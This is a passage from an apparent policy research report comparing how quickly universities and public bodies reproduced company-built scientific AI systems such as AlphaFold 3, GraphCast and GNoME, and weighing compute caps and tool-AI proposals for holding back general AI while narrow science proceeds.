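Companies produced several of the earliest versions. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, and ByteDance released Protenix in January 2025. A laboratory at MIT released Boltz-1 between those dates, and its developers have since formed a company. OpenFold took longer, releasing its first preview on 28 October 2025. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* explains that companies could use the preview for drug development, which AlphaFold 3's licence forbids.

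One reason for the delay was that OpenFold had to generate its own training data. AlphaFold 3 had learned from tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions. OpenFold's technical report describes predicting two structures for each of about 13 million protein sequences and keeping the one with the higher confidence score. The team again used AlphaFold 2's published weights to make these predictions.

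The outlet Understanding AI estimates that the donated computing was worth about $17 million, of which AlQuraishi attributes about $15 million to the dataset. Drug companies provided much of the project's support because they did not want to depend on Google. In return, they get early access to the models and a vote on research priorities. Split 37 ways, as the outlet suggests, the computing comes to about $460,000 each, which is cheap for a drug company but more than most university groups can afford. Amazon, AMD, NVIDIA and the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory also contributed to the second preview, which the team trained on 256 NVIDIA H100 processors. In March 2026, the OpenFold Consortium also released the training data so that others could retrain the model from scratch.

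Developers disagree about whether any of these models equalled AlphaFold 3. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that Protenix-v1, released that February, was the first open model to beat it with the same data cut-off, model size and computing budget. OpenFold found that no reproduction matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule, a finding that is more persuasive than ByteDance's claim because it counts against OpenFold's own model. AlphaFold 3 was the best at placing drug-like molecules, and it improved more than the others when researchers generated hundreds of predictions for an antibody.

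### The comparison with IsoDDE

By then Isomorphic Labs had moved further ahead. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a proprietary drug-design system. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the drug-like molecules and binding sites that differ most from the training examples. On a difficult set of antibodies, IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1.

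In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called Isomorphic's new AI "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that outsiders knew nothing of the details. Isomorphic may have had access to drug companies' private structures, but Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data explained the result because his own team was still making gains with public data.

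Open models improved quickly over the next five months, at least for antibodies. Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2 in May, and Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE in July. Researchers judge these models' predictions with DockQ, which scores how well a predicted contact between two molecules matches the real one, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.23 counts as acceptable. The table gives the percentage of antibody contacts predicted at this level in three tests.

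| Model | Structures released recently (OpenDDE's developers) | FoldBench (Tamarind Bio) | Harder test (Tamarind Bio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 66.4 | 76.1 | 64.5 |
| ESMFold2 | 51.0 | 71.1 | 65.5 |
| Protenix | 50.0 (version 1) | 67.1 (version 2) | 58.2 (version 2) |
| Boltz-1 | 25.0 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenFold3 | 21.9 | Not given | Not given |
| AlphaFold 3 | Not given | 47.9 | 60.9 |

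The first column comes from *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The other two are from Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, whose AlphaFold 3 scores come from earlier publications. Tamarind sells access to the open models, so it has an interest in their success, but it reported that Protenix scored below AlphaFold 3 on the harder test. OpenDDE and ESMFold2 lead AlphaFold 3 by more than 20 points on FoldBench but by less than five on the harder test, so much of their apparent advantage may depend on which antibodies the testers choose.

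Nobody outside Isomorphic can run IsoDDE on the same structures. Hua and colleagues say OpenDDE reaches IsoDDE's level, although their own chart still shows a gap on antibodies. They don't claim that it matches IsoDDE on drug-like molecules, the area where IsoDDE had most impressed AlQuraishi.

Catching up has also become more expensive. Training OpenDDE took about 414,000 processor-hours, or $1.2 million at the price Keisler paid in 2022. That is about 60 times the cost of training one AlphaFold 2 model, calculated the same way.

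### ECMWF's AIFS and the shared Anemoi code

ECMWF hesitated for years over replacing its physical model. But it started its machine-learning project in the summer of 2023, and by October its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) was making live forecasts.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *AIFS* that Keisler's model and GraphCast inspired the design. The first version had a mesh like GraphCast's, but with about 10,000 points instead of 40,962, and forecast on a grid of about one degree. In February 2024 the team moved to ERA5's full resolution and replaced message passing on the mesh with attention along bands of latitude. They kept GraphCast's method of gradually lengthening the training forecasts to three days. Training took about a week on 64 A100s, which would have cost some $30,000 at Keisler's price.

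At longer range, AIFS forecasts were as accurate as IFS forecasts made more than 12 hours later. AIFS scored much closer to GraphCast than to IFS, and either network could outscore the other for weeks at a time. Like the company models, AIFS produced blurred forecasts and underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones.

AIFS became operational in February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July. For the ensemble, ECMWF tried the diffusion technique used in image generators, but got better results at lower cost by training directly on the continuous ranked probability score:

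CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the forecasts of individual ensemble members, y is what happened, and a lower score is better. In the earlier example, a storm will bring a town either winds of 20 metres per second or calm. If every member forecasts 10, the score is 10 whichever happens. If half the members forecast 20 and half forecast 0, the score is 10 − 5 = 5. This score therefore favours an ensemble that includes both possibilities over the blurred forecast that squared error favoured.

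ECMWF also turned the AIFS code into Anemoi, an open framework that other weather services can use to build their own models. Norwegian researchers and their partners used it to build a global model with extra detail over the Nordic countries. More than 12 of ECMWF's member states now use the code and contribute to it, so a small weather service doesn't have to catch up by itself.

NOAA, the US weather agency, built its AI Global Forecast System by taking GraphCast, a company's finished model, and training it further on the agency's own analyses. The system became operational in December 2025. NOAA also runs an AI ensemble and a hybrid that combines AI forecasts with those of its physical model. Starting from GraphCast gave NOAA a working system with less effort, but the system's forecasts provide little evidence of what the agency could have built alone.

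### WeatherNext 3 and the current lead

Google has also continued to develop its weather models. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that issues a new forecast every hour, on a 0.1-degree grid for surface weather. The model takes in recent satellite images directly, in addition to ECMWF's analysis.

In a comparison of live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026, Google's WeatherNext 3 was about 10 per cent better on average than the second version of ECMWF's AI ensemble for the upper atmosphere in the first week of the forecast. Rasp and colleagues equate an improvement of about 5 per cent with six hours of extra range, so a 10 per cent lead may be equal to around half a day.

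Google designed and ran this test, which covered only six weeks of one summer. The surface comparison also favours WeatherNext 3 because its grid is finer. Even so, the model's lead in the upper atmosphere is broad enough that Google is probably ahead. ECMWF's ensemble roughly equalled WeatherNext 2 on surface temperature and did well against it on rainfall. Google had published WeatherNext 2 a little over a year earlier, so ECMWF is about a year behind on those measures.

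Google's lead still depends on ECMWF's data. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on ERA5 and on ECMWF's operational data through June 2026, including trial output from an IFS upgrade that ECMWF did not officially introduce until May.

### Open models for materials

In materials science, it is hard to say who was catching up with whom. In 2022, before DeepMind's GNoME paper, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published M3GNet, an open model of the forces between atoms in almost any material. Cambridge's MACE-MP-0 came out a month after the GNoME paper, too soon to be a copy of DeepMind's force model.

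Riebesell and colleagues published a public test of how well models predict crystal stability in 2025. A model from Meta came first and one from the start-up Orbital Materials second, followed by SevenNet, from Seoul National University, and MACE. The online ranking has changed many times since, but the published order shows that universities were close behind the companies in model design.

Data was a bigger problem for universities, since few could pay for DFT calculations on GNoME's scale. Meta eased the shortage in October 2024 by publicly releasing more than 110 million DFT calculations. University groups that train on them can now build models that compete with those from companies, but they still rely on calculations that a company paid for.

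### Estimates of the years gained

A short catch-up time doesn't show how long the first breakthrough would have taken without the companies. In 2018, AlQuraishi expected protein structure predictions to score above 90 GDT_TS only in the late 2020s. If "late" means 2027 to 2029, AlphaFold 2 came seven to nine years early. He later estimated that it came at least five or six years early.

AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast may understate DeepMind's contribution, because he made it after the first AlphaFold had raised expectations. It is also only one person's forecast, and he could not have known how many other technology companies would take up the problem.

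Nobody made a comparable forecast for weather models, but the usual pace of progress allows a rough estimate. Rasp and colleagues cite a rule that forecasts have traditionally gained about one day of range per decade, so the 12-hour lead of AIFS over IFS equals about five years of ordinary improvement. That gain came from machine learning as a whole, including Keisler's work, and the companies' share is probably smaller. ECMWF took only about eight months from the start of its project to build a network close to GraphCast, and Keisler's paper might have persuaded it to start in 2022 or 2023 even if no company had entered the field. A delay of one to three years without the companies seems plausible.

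### Why copying is easier

RoseTTAFold took seven months, and AlQuraishi thought that academics working alone would have needed at least five years to match AlphaFold 2. The difference is mostly the cost of searching. Suppose that testing a design costs c and that each design has a probability p of working. A team that tests one design after another should expect to spend

c / p

before it succeeds. If one design in 20 works, the search costs as much as 20 runs, while a team that already knows which design works can pay for a single run. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that OpenFold largely reproduced AlphaFold 2 on its first training run, whereas DeepMind had spent two years on versions it later abandoned.

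The first team also takes the risk that no design will work, which affects who is willing to fund it. ECMWF's member states backed its project strongly in 2023, after live tests had shown that the company models worked, and drug companies joined OpenFold after AlphaFold 2 had proved useful. The same spending would have been much harder to justify in 2018.

A known result also makes mistakes easier to find. The first OpenFold3 preview had several programming errors, including one in which the code multiplied the identity numbers of two protein chains instead of checking whether they matched. The team had AlphaFold 3's scores to aim for, so a lower score was a sign that something needed fixing. Without such a target, an inventor can't easily tell whether a disappointing score comes from a programming error or a bad idea.

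The groups that copied these systems often used parts of the originals. OpenFold generated training data with DeepMind's weights, and NOAA started from GraphCast itself. Universities' performance at CASP14 is a better guide to what they would have achieved alone. The runner-up's median error there was nearly three times AlphaFold 2's.

Some of the recent progress was independent, however. Biohub released ESMFold2 less than four months after Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, and Isomorphic had revealed almost nothing about how IsoDDE works. Biohub had also used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five disease targets and had tested them in the laboratory, so most of the work must have begun before Isomorphic's announcement. By 2026, a non-profit institute could evidently improve greatly on AlphaFold 3 at about the same time as Alphabet's own drug company. But Biohub did so with researchers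 it had recruited from EvolutionaryScale, the company that Alexander Rives founded after Meta laid off his protein group, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026).

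## Comparable advances made outside the large technology companies

The catch-up times cover only cases in which a company was ahead, so they cannot show how often companies lead. The choice of the six systems has the same fault, because all six are famous company products.

Suppose that researchers use AI to make 100 equally important scientific advances, 90 at universities and 10 at companies. Companies have press offices and well-known names, so suppose also that 60 per cent of their advances become famous, compared with 10 per cent of the universities'. The companies' share of the famous advances is then

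(0.6 × 10) / (0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 90) = 6 / 15 = 40 per cent

although they made only 10 per cent of the total. Anyone who lists only the famous company systems will have six entries, and would have the same six if universities had made 900 advances instead of 90. Statisticians call this selection bias.

Some findings about the six are not undermined by selection bias. At CASP14 the assessors scored all 97 groups in the same way, so DeepMind's victory there does not depend on how the examples were chosen. The broader claim that breakthroughs in narrow scientific AI come from general AI developers is more vulnerable to this bias. Testing it requires cases that began elsewhere and, better still, counts of where breakthroughs began.

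### Protein design at the University of Washington

David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold 2. Baker's group had designed a protein with a new fold in 2003 using physics-based software, so the prize did not reward AI alone. His institute has also led AI-based protein design.

Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. A researcher starts with a function, such as binding to one site on a virus, and needs a protein that will perform it. Baker's institute divides the work between two neural networks.

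The first, RFdiffusion, designs the shape. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, took structures from the Protein Data Bank and scrambled them in up to 200 steps. In simplified form, the position x of an amino acid becomes

scrambled x = √a × original x + √(1 − a) × random noise

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the steps go on. The team trained the network to recover the original structure. To design a new protein, the network starts from pure noise, predicts a finished structure, moves part of the way towards it and repeats. This technique, diffusion, was already familiar from image generators. The user can hold the target in place throughout, so that the new protein forms around it.

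ProteinMPNN then chooses the amino acids. It is a graph network with about 1.7 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GraphCast. In *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) gave it the backbones of natural proteins and had it fill in the sequences. It chose the natural amino acid at 52.4 per cent of positions, compared with 32.9 per cent for Rosetta, the established physics-based program. For a protein of 100 amino acids, it took 1.2 seconds, while Rosetta took more than four minutes.

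Knowledge of proteins helped Dauparas and colleagues look beyond the network's score for recovering natural amino acids. When they blurred the training structures slightly, that score fell but the sequences improved. With a blur of 0.3 ångströms, the network produced two to three times as many sequences that AlphaFold 2 predicted would fold closely into the intended shape. The team suspected that solving a crystal structure leaves traces of each amino acid in the exact coordinates, and that a network trained on unblurred coordinates learns to use those traces.

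ProteinMPNN generated 96 new sequences for a set of designed shapes whose original sequences had mostly produced insoluble proteins. In laboratory tests, 73 of the new proteins dissolved. Watson and colleagues used both networks to design proteins to bind to five targets, made 95 for each, and found that 19 per cent bound, about 100 times the success rate of their earlier method. An electron microscope image of one design attached to an influenza protein matched the plan to within 0.63 ångströms.

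None of the RFdiffusion paper's 28 authors worked at a company, but they relied on DeepMind's work. The paper attributes only a factor of ten in the hundredfold improvement to RFdiffusion itself. The other factor of ten came from using DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 to discard unpromising designs before the laboratory tests. RFdiffusion also started from the trained parameters of RoseTTAFold, which was partly based on DeepMind's ideas. Training RFdiffusion without those parameters worked far less well.

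The institute's lead in design has lasted. *Ensemble-conditioned protein sequence design with Caliby*, a 2025 paper on a newer method, still calls ProteinMPNN the dominant model for choosing sequences. Baker's group has continued the other line of work with RFdiffusion3. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to interactions between all the atoms of proteins and other molecules.

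### Halicin and Deep Potential

Two earlier university projects did not depend on AlphaFold 2. In early 2020 James Collins, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at MIT announced halicin, a candidate antibiotic. They had tested 2,335 compounds to see which ones stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then used the results to train a graph network, which represents atoms as points and chemical bonds as links. The network scored about 6,000 compounds from a library of existing and experimental drugs. The team tested the 99 most promising, and 51 of them stopped the bacterium from growing.

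Halicin, which other researchers had once studied as a diabetes treatment, was the most interesting because its structure is unlike that of standard antibiotics. It cured mice infected with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resisted every antibiotic tested, but it is still a long way from being a medicine. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that clinical trials remain slow and expensive however quickly a network proposes candidates.

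The MIT team had no large archive, so they made their own training data at the laboratory bench, and the dataset was tiny compared with ERA5. But they did have machine-learning specialists, including Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola, another author of the halicin paper. The two had also co-written the 2019 paper on the graph network that ProteinMPNN was later based on, and they went on to co-write the RFdiffusion paper.

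Deep Potential, which Linfeng Zhang, Roberto Car, Weinan E and colleagues published in 2018, came mostly from Princeton. It speeds up simulations of moving atoms. DFT can calculate the forces on the atoms at every step, but its cost rises so steeply with their number that such simulations rarely go beyond a few thousand. Zhang and his colleagues trained a network on DFT results to give each atom an energy that depends only on its neighbours:

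E = Σᵢ Eᵢ(neighbours of atom i), and force on atom i = −∂E/∂xᵢ

The computation needed for this sum grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. In 2020 a team from several universities and public laboratories used the method to simulate more than 100 million atoms on Summit, a US government supercomputer. The team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in high-performance computing. The force model that DeepMind trained on GNoME's calculations in 2023 was of the same general kind, so the company came to this field later.

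### Forecasts made directly from observations

The companies' weather models still needed ECMWF's analysis as a starting point. In January 2024 Stephan Rasp of Google thought that systems without this dependence were "probably many years in the future". Six months later, *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a system and quoted his remark.

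Aardvark Weather came from Cambridge and several partners. One network turns readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons into a map of the present atmosphere. A second predicts how the atmosphere will change over the following days, and a third converts the maps into forecasts for particular places. The team trained the first two partly on ERA5, a record of past weather made with the help of a physical model, but the finished system needs no such model. It uses about 8 per cent of the observations available to traditional systems and produces a forecast in roughly a second on four A100 chips.

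Aardvark was less accurate than the best company models, and its grid points were about 157 kilometres apart. In tests on 2018 weather, its global forecasts of surface temperature and pressure were more accurate than the US model's at every range, but ECMWF's IFS was usually more accurate than Aardvark for the first several days. For Z500, the large-scale pressure pattern, Aardvark was less accurate than both for the first eight days.

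The comparison with weather stations is more impressive, partly because stations record actual conditions, whereas ERA5 is partly a model's output. Aardvark's temperature forecasts for the United States were about as good as the National Weather Service's, which combine more than 30 models with the judgement of human forecasters. In West Africa, Aardvark was more accurate than IFS at every range, even after the team had corrected IFS for its systematic errors at each station.

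The FuXi weather model comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. The first version, published in 2023, made 15-day forecasts but needed an existing analysis of the atmosphere to start from. *FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) added a network that produces its own analysis every six hours from satellite data and the previous forecast. The team's partners included the Chinese weather service but no company.

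Sun and colleagues measured how long forecasts stayed useful with the anomaly correlation:

ACC = Σ w(f − c)(o − c) / √( Σ w(f − c)² × Σ w(o − c)² )

Here f is the forecast, o the actual weather, c the normal weather for the time of year, and w a weight for the area of each grid cell. A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists commonly treat anything above 0.6 as useful. By this measure, FuXi Weather's forecasts of Z500 remained useful for 9.5 days and those of IFS for 9.25 days. FuXi Weather's forecasts remained useful for longer on seven of 15 variables and for equally long on six. But IFS was more accurate at short range, and on Z500 it remained more accurate for over a week.

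In central Africa, Sun and colleagues report useful forecasts for all ten days, compared with about two days for IFS. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the region has few weather stations and the reference maps used for scoring rely heavily on a physical model. Even so, both university-led systems did well in places where traditional forecasting serves people badly. Google's WeatherNext 3, released two years later, still uses ECMWF's analysis.

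### Evo 2 and dependence on companies

Aardvark also had some ties to the companies. One author worked at Microsoft Research, and another had moved to Google DeepMind. DeepMind, Huawei and Microsoft had each helped fund members of the team. Anna Vaughan, the first author, had also worked on Aurora. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, supplied the computing.

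Evo 2 depended on a company much more directly. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, built it with NVIDIA, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. The model learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. It can take in a million letters at once and write new sequences as long as a small genome. The largest version has 40 billion parameters. A common rule for estimating training compute is

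FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training data

which gives 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is some 260 times the estimate for GraphCast, and would cost about $14 million at the price Keisler paid. The 32 chips that trained Aurora would have needed about 18 years. Arc used more than 2,000 of NVIDIA's newer H100 chips, and NVIDIA's engineers were among the developers. Evo 2 is therefore better evidence that a non-profit can lead such a project than that it can do without a company.

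Genomics may not need models of that size. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, with 200 million parameters, outperformed a 40-billion-parameter model. A university group could train a model of GPN-Star's size on its own.

Researchers also depend on companies when they adapt a finished model. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 253 were made by further training an existing model. Of these, 58 started from ESM-2, the protein language model behind ESMFold, so the work of Meta's disbanded protein team still supports a good deal of academic biology. The next most common starting point was the university-built ProtBERT, with 15 models.

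### Counts of scientific models

Across AI as a whole, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts from 2025, or 91.6 per cent. Academia produced one, industry and academia together produced five, and other organisations produced two.

The count depends heavily on how Epoch AI, whose database it uses, defines a "notable" model. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion* criteria, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train (or 1 per cent of the most expensive model's cost, if that is higher), has a million monthly users, was the best at a recognised task, or has similar historical importance. Epoch AI's *AI models* page gives a lower citation threshold of 1,000. The cost and user criteria favour chatbots. GraphCast's final run cost far less than $1 million, and Epoch AI cites it as an example of a model that qualifies through performance.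 The database also covers specialised fields less thoroughly than language and vision.

For science alone, Stanford HAI concludes that most models come from academic and government institutions, while industry leads in weather and climate. Its tables name the developers of 24 selected foundation models from 2025. Sorted by those names, they divide as follows:

| Field | No company | Company with public or non-profit partners | Companies only | Total |
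|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, astronomy, chemistry and materials | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Biology | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Earth science, including weather | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| All | 10 | 9 | 5 | 24 |

Universities, public bodies or non-profits took part in 19 of the 24 models, and companies in 14. Nine were joint projects, and either group has a majority if it is credited with them. Government laboratories joined about a third of the projects but built none alone. The list is small and selective, and not all the models were new. Cambridge's MACE-MP-0, for instance, had been available since 2023. Even so, ten of the models involved no company, while the count of notable models from the same year includes only three from academia and other organisations, so most of the ten evidently did not qualify as notable.

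Epoch AI found a similar reversal in biology. Universities produced the vast majority of the 1,196 models, but companies were far more prominent among the 72 that it classed as notable. The criteria here were different and included publication in *Nature* or *Science*, more than 100 citations, and a well-known developer. The selection therefore depended partly on fame, as in the example of the 100 advances.

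The notable group also includes general language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's percentages imply that the survey contains about 22 such models, which would be three in ten of the notable models if all of them counted as notable. Without them, the companies' lead would be smaller and might disappear. However, the survey misses models that drug and biotechnology companies do not release, so it understates industry's total output.

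Companies become more common as models get larger:

| Model | Subject | Parameters | Company among the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | Protein sequences | 1.7 million | None |
| AION-1 | Astronomy | Up to 3.1 billion | None |
| PhysiX | Physics simulations | 4.5 billion | None |
| Evo 2 | DNA | Up to 40 billion | NVIDIA |
| xTrimoPGLM | Proteins | 100 billion | BioMap |

PhysiX, from the University of California, Los Angeles, shows that a university can train a model with several billion parameters. The two much larger models both had a company partner, although one of those partners, BioMap, is not a general AI developer. Most biology models are far smaller than those two. Epoch AI thinks the quality and supply of data limit biology models more than computing power does.

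### The kinds of advance that companies lead

Companies have led most clearly in protein structure prediction and global weather forecasting. Both fields had a large public archive and a score that a computer could calculate, and both benefited from heavy engineering. An archive and a score are not enough to put companies ahead. Hydrologists have a public dataset of 671 American river basins and can test a model simply by comparing predicted with measured river flow. In 2019 a team led from Johannes Kepler University Linz trained one network on hundreds of these basins together, and it outperformed the traditional models. The dataset was small enough for a modest computer, so a company's engineers and chips would have been much less of an advantage.

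Universities have done better where the only real test is an experiment. Dauparas and colleagues note that a computer can score a predicted structure, but a designed protein has to fold and work in the laboratory. Watson and colleagues made and tested more than 1,000 designed proteins for the RFdiffusion paper, and the halicin team grew bacteria to obtain its training data. Such groups already had the laboratories and knew which results to distrust. GNoME, by contrast, involved an enormous number of calculations and few experiments.

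Deep Potential is an exception to this division, because its record simulation needed as much engineering as any company project. The team's engineers came from universities, and they used a government laboratory's computer. Universities also had an opening in weather forecasting, because most companies had started from the tidy maps of ERA5 rather than from raw observations, which are patchy and awkward to use.

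The companies' advantage may spread to more of biology. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has bought the drug-discovery start-up Coefficient Bio and formed a partnership with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which also supports Baker's work. OpenAI has partnerships with two biotechnology companies. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects that such investments could move innovation from universities to industry, although it also lists a deal in which the non-profit Biohub acquired the company EvolutionaryScale.

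## Can narrow science advance while general AI is held back?

Universities and public institutes have made important advances with narrow systems, so holding back general AI would not stop such science, though it might slow it down. Supporters of selective advancement expect the slowdown to be small, and some cite AlphaFold as an example.

### Differential development and tool AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the broader idea, differential technological development, in works including the book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technological development*, a summary of the concept, quotes Bostrom's 2019 definition. The strategy is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). This can work even if someone eventually builds every feasible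 technology, because a protective technology may only need to arrive before the dangerous one.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made the idea more practical. They model it on climate policy, in which governments speed up low-emission technologies that can replace polluting ones. They distinguish technologies that increase a risk from defensive, safety and substitute technologies that reduce it. To use the approach, a government must be able to predict what a technology will do and change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable". An earlier version of the paper adds that the approach may still be useful after a harmful technology has spread widely.

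Two physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, have applied similar reasoning to AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that developers should build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these or stays under firm human control. The essay's main example of a capable narrow tool is AlphaGo. AlphaFold appears in a footnote, which puts its computation at "only 100,000th of GPT-4's FLOP number". The estimates given earlier put one AlphaFold 2 model closer to a 7,000th, which is still tiny.

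In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific ...". He would allow every tool that meets national safety standards, and pause more general systems until their developers can offer numerical safety guarantees like those for jet engines. The essay alludes to AlphaFold when it says "Tool AI just won the Nobel Prize". *The 95% AI*, Web Summit's AI-generated summary of a 2025 talk by Tegmark, lists AlphaFold among the controllable tools.

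Tegmark's definition depends on control, so it could include a general assistant that reliably obeys its users. AlphaFold easily meets both definitions, which makes it a poor test of where the boundary lies.

Developers of general AI also cite AlphaFold, but to support the opposite policy. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google, in Fortune (2026), call it "our first major proof point" of what AI can do for science, then discuss newer tools such as the AI co-scientist. The example doesn't settle the matter for either side, because AlphaFold 2 shows that a narrow system can be very useful, but a laboratory pursuing general intelligence built it.

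In 2026 more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. In the same programme, Tegmark argued that safety standards would let companies focus on goals such as curing cancer.

### Three kinds of dependence

A narrow system can depend on a general model. AlphaProof, for example, used a Gemini model to translate its training problems into Lean. None of the six systems from 2021 to 2024 depended on a general model.

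Narrow scientific progress can also depend on a general AI developer's staff, money and willingness to take risks. AlphaFold 2 is the clearest example, and the clearest exception is Keisler's weather model, which one person built on a rented chip.

Finally, almost every narrow system depends on a wider supply of chips, software, methods and trained people. ECMWF lists four things that made the rise of machine learning possible, and only one of them, data, came from weather centres. ECMWF itself holds more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes). Chip companies customised their hardware for deep learning. The two software libraries that ECMWF names, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook. The methods include transformers and diffusion networks, which researchers developed mainly for language and images.

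Closing any single company would not cut off this supply, because the libraries are free and the papers are public. But a policy that shrank the whole AI industry could reduce it, even if every existing narrow model kept running.

### Three views of the tie

The best case that narrow science depends heavily on general AI starts with Kohli's account of DeepMind. Kohli wants problems that need "the best AI research, and the best compute and data, all coming together". General AI developers keep most of these in one place because they expect general AI to pay for them. DeepMind won clearly at CASP14 although its competitors had the same public data, and ECMWF committed to a learned forecast model only after companies had shown that one could work. On this view, holding back general AI would delay the next AlphaFold by years or keep anyone from attempting it.

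Those who think narrow science depends only loosely on general AI can point to how quickly others caught up with the general-purpose labs, often within a year or two, and to universities' lead in protein design. Small models also remain competitive. Stanford HAI reports that MSAPairformer, a protein language model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a standard benchmark. It also finds that the clearest breakthroughs tend to come in fields that already had strong data, and governments paid for much of that data.

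A third view is that narrow science does depend on general AI companies, but governments could end that dependence. The companies supplied engineers, computers and several years of patient funding, and a state can provide all three. The final training runs for the scientific models cost less than many laboratory instruments. Sandbrink and colleagues likewise see research funding as one way for governments to change the order in which technologies arrive. But a government must pay before anyone knows whether a method will work, and public institutions were reluctant to do that in 2018.

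The three views lead to different predictions about policy:

| Measure | If the tie is strong | If the tie is loose | If the tie is a funding choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on very large training runs | Narrow work shrinks as companies expect less profit | Almost no effect | Almost no effect if public budgets replace any lost company money |
| Closure of frontier laboratories | Few first breakthroughs for many years | Short delays while others take over | Delays last until governments hire similar teams |
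| Limits on AI chips | Narrow work slows along with general AI | Small groups manage with few chips | The effect depends on how many chips governments reserve for science |

### A cap on very large training runs

Aguirre proposes limiting the total computation behind any AI model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which a model runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed limit is roughly the capacity of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, while GraphCast runs on one chip. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP.

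A cap at this level would not restrict today's narrow scientific models. Training GraphCast took less than a 100,000th of the permitted compute. Even Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model, used about a 450th and would fall below the reporting threshold.

The position could change as biology models grow. The time before they reach a fixed cap is

years = ln(cap / present compute) / ln(yearly growth factor)

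If biology models grow 3.7-fold each year from Evo 2 in 2025, the rate Epoch AI found for protein language models, they would reach the cap in about 4.7 years, around the end of the decade. Aguirre also expects that governments may have to lower the cap, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computation. A study he cites found that the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the cap fell at that rate while biology models kept growing, the gap would shrink by a factor of 9.25 (3.7 × 2.5) each year and disappear in less than three years.

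This is a rough projection, and the success of small models such as GPN-Star suggests that biologists may not need ever larger models. But a falling cap would eventually require an exemption for narrow systems. Aguirre offers narrow or weak systems a "safe harbor" from the strictest legal liability, but the cap on computation applies to all models. An inspector could probably check such an exemption fairly easily, because a model trained only on DNA or weather maps is clearly different from a chatbot.

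Such an exemption could not rest on the assumption that narrow systems are safe. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Kohli says DeepMind consulted more than fifty experts in biosecurity, research and industry before putting AlphaFold online as a free server. Biology is a difficult case for differential development because the same model might help both a vaccine designer and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

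If the strong view is right, a cap would also affect science less directly, by reducing the profits that companies expect from general AI. They might then cut scientific work first, as Meta did. Aguirre instead expects them to put their resources into smaller, more specialised models. There is no precedent for such a cap, but a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is about twice the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so companies would still have a large general AI business to pay for science.

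### Closing the frontier laboratories

Closure would be much harsher than the caps. The closest proposal Aguirre discusses is *A Narrow Path*, a plan to put all frontier AI development under a single international body. Aguirre endorses it but thinks it would require even more political will than the caps.

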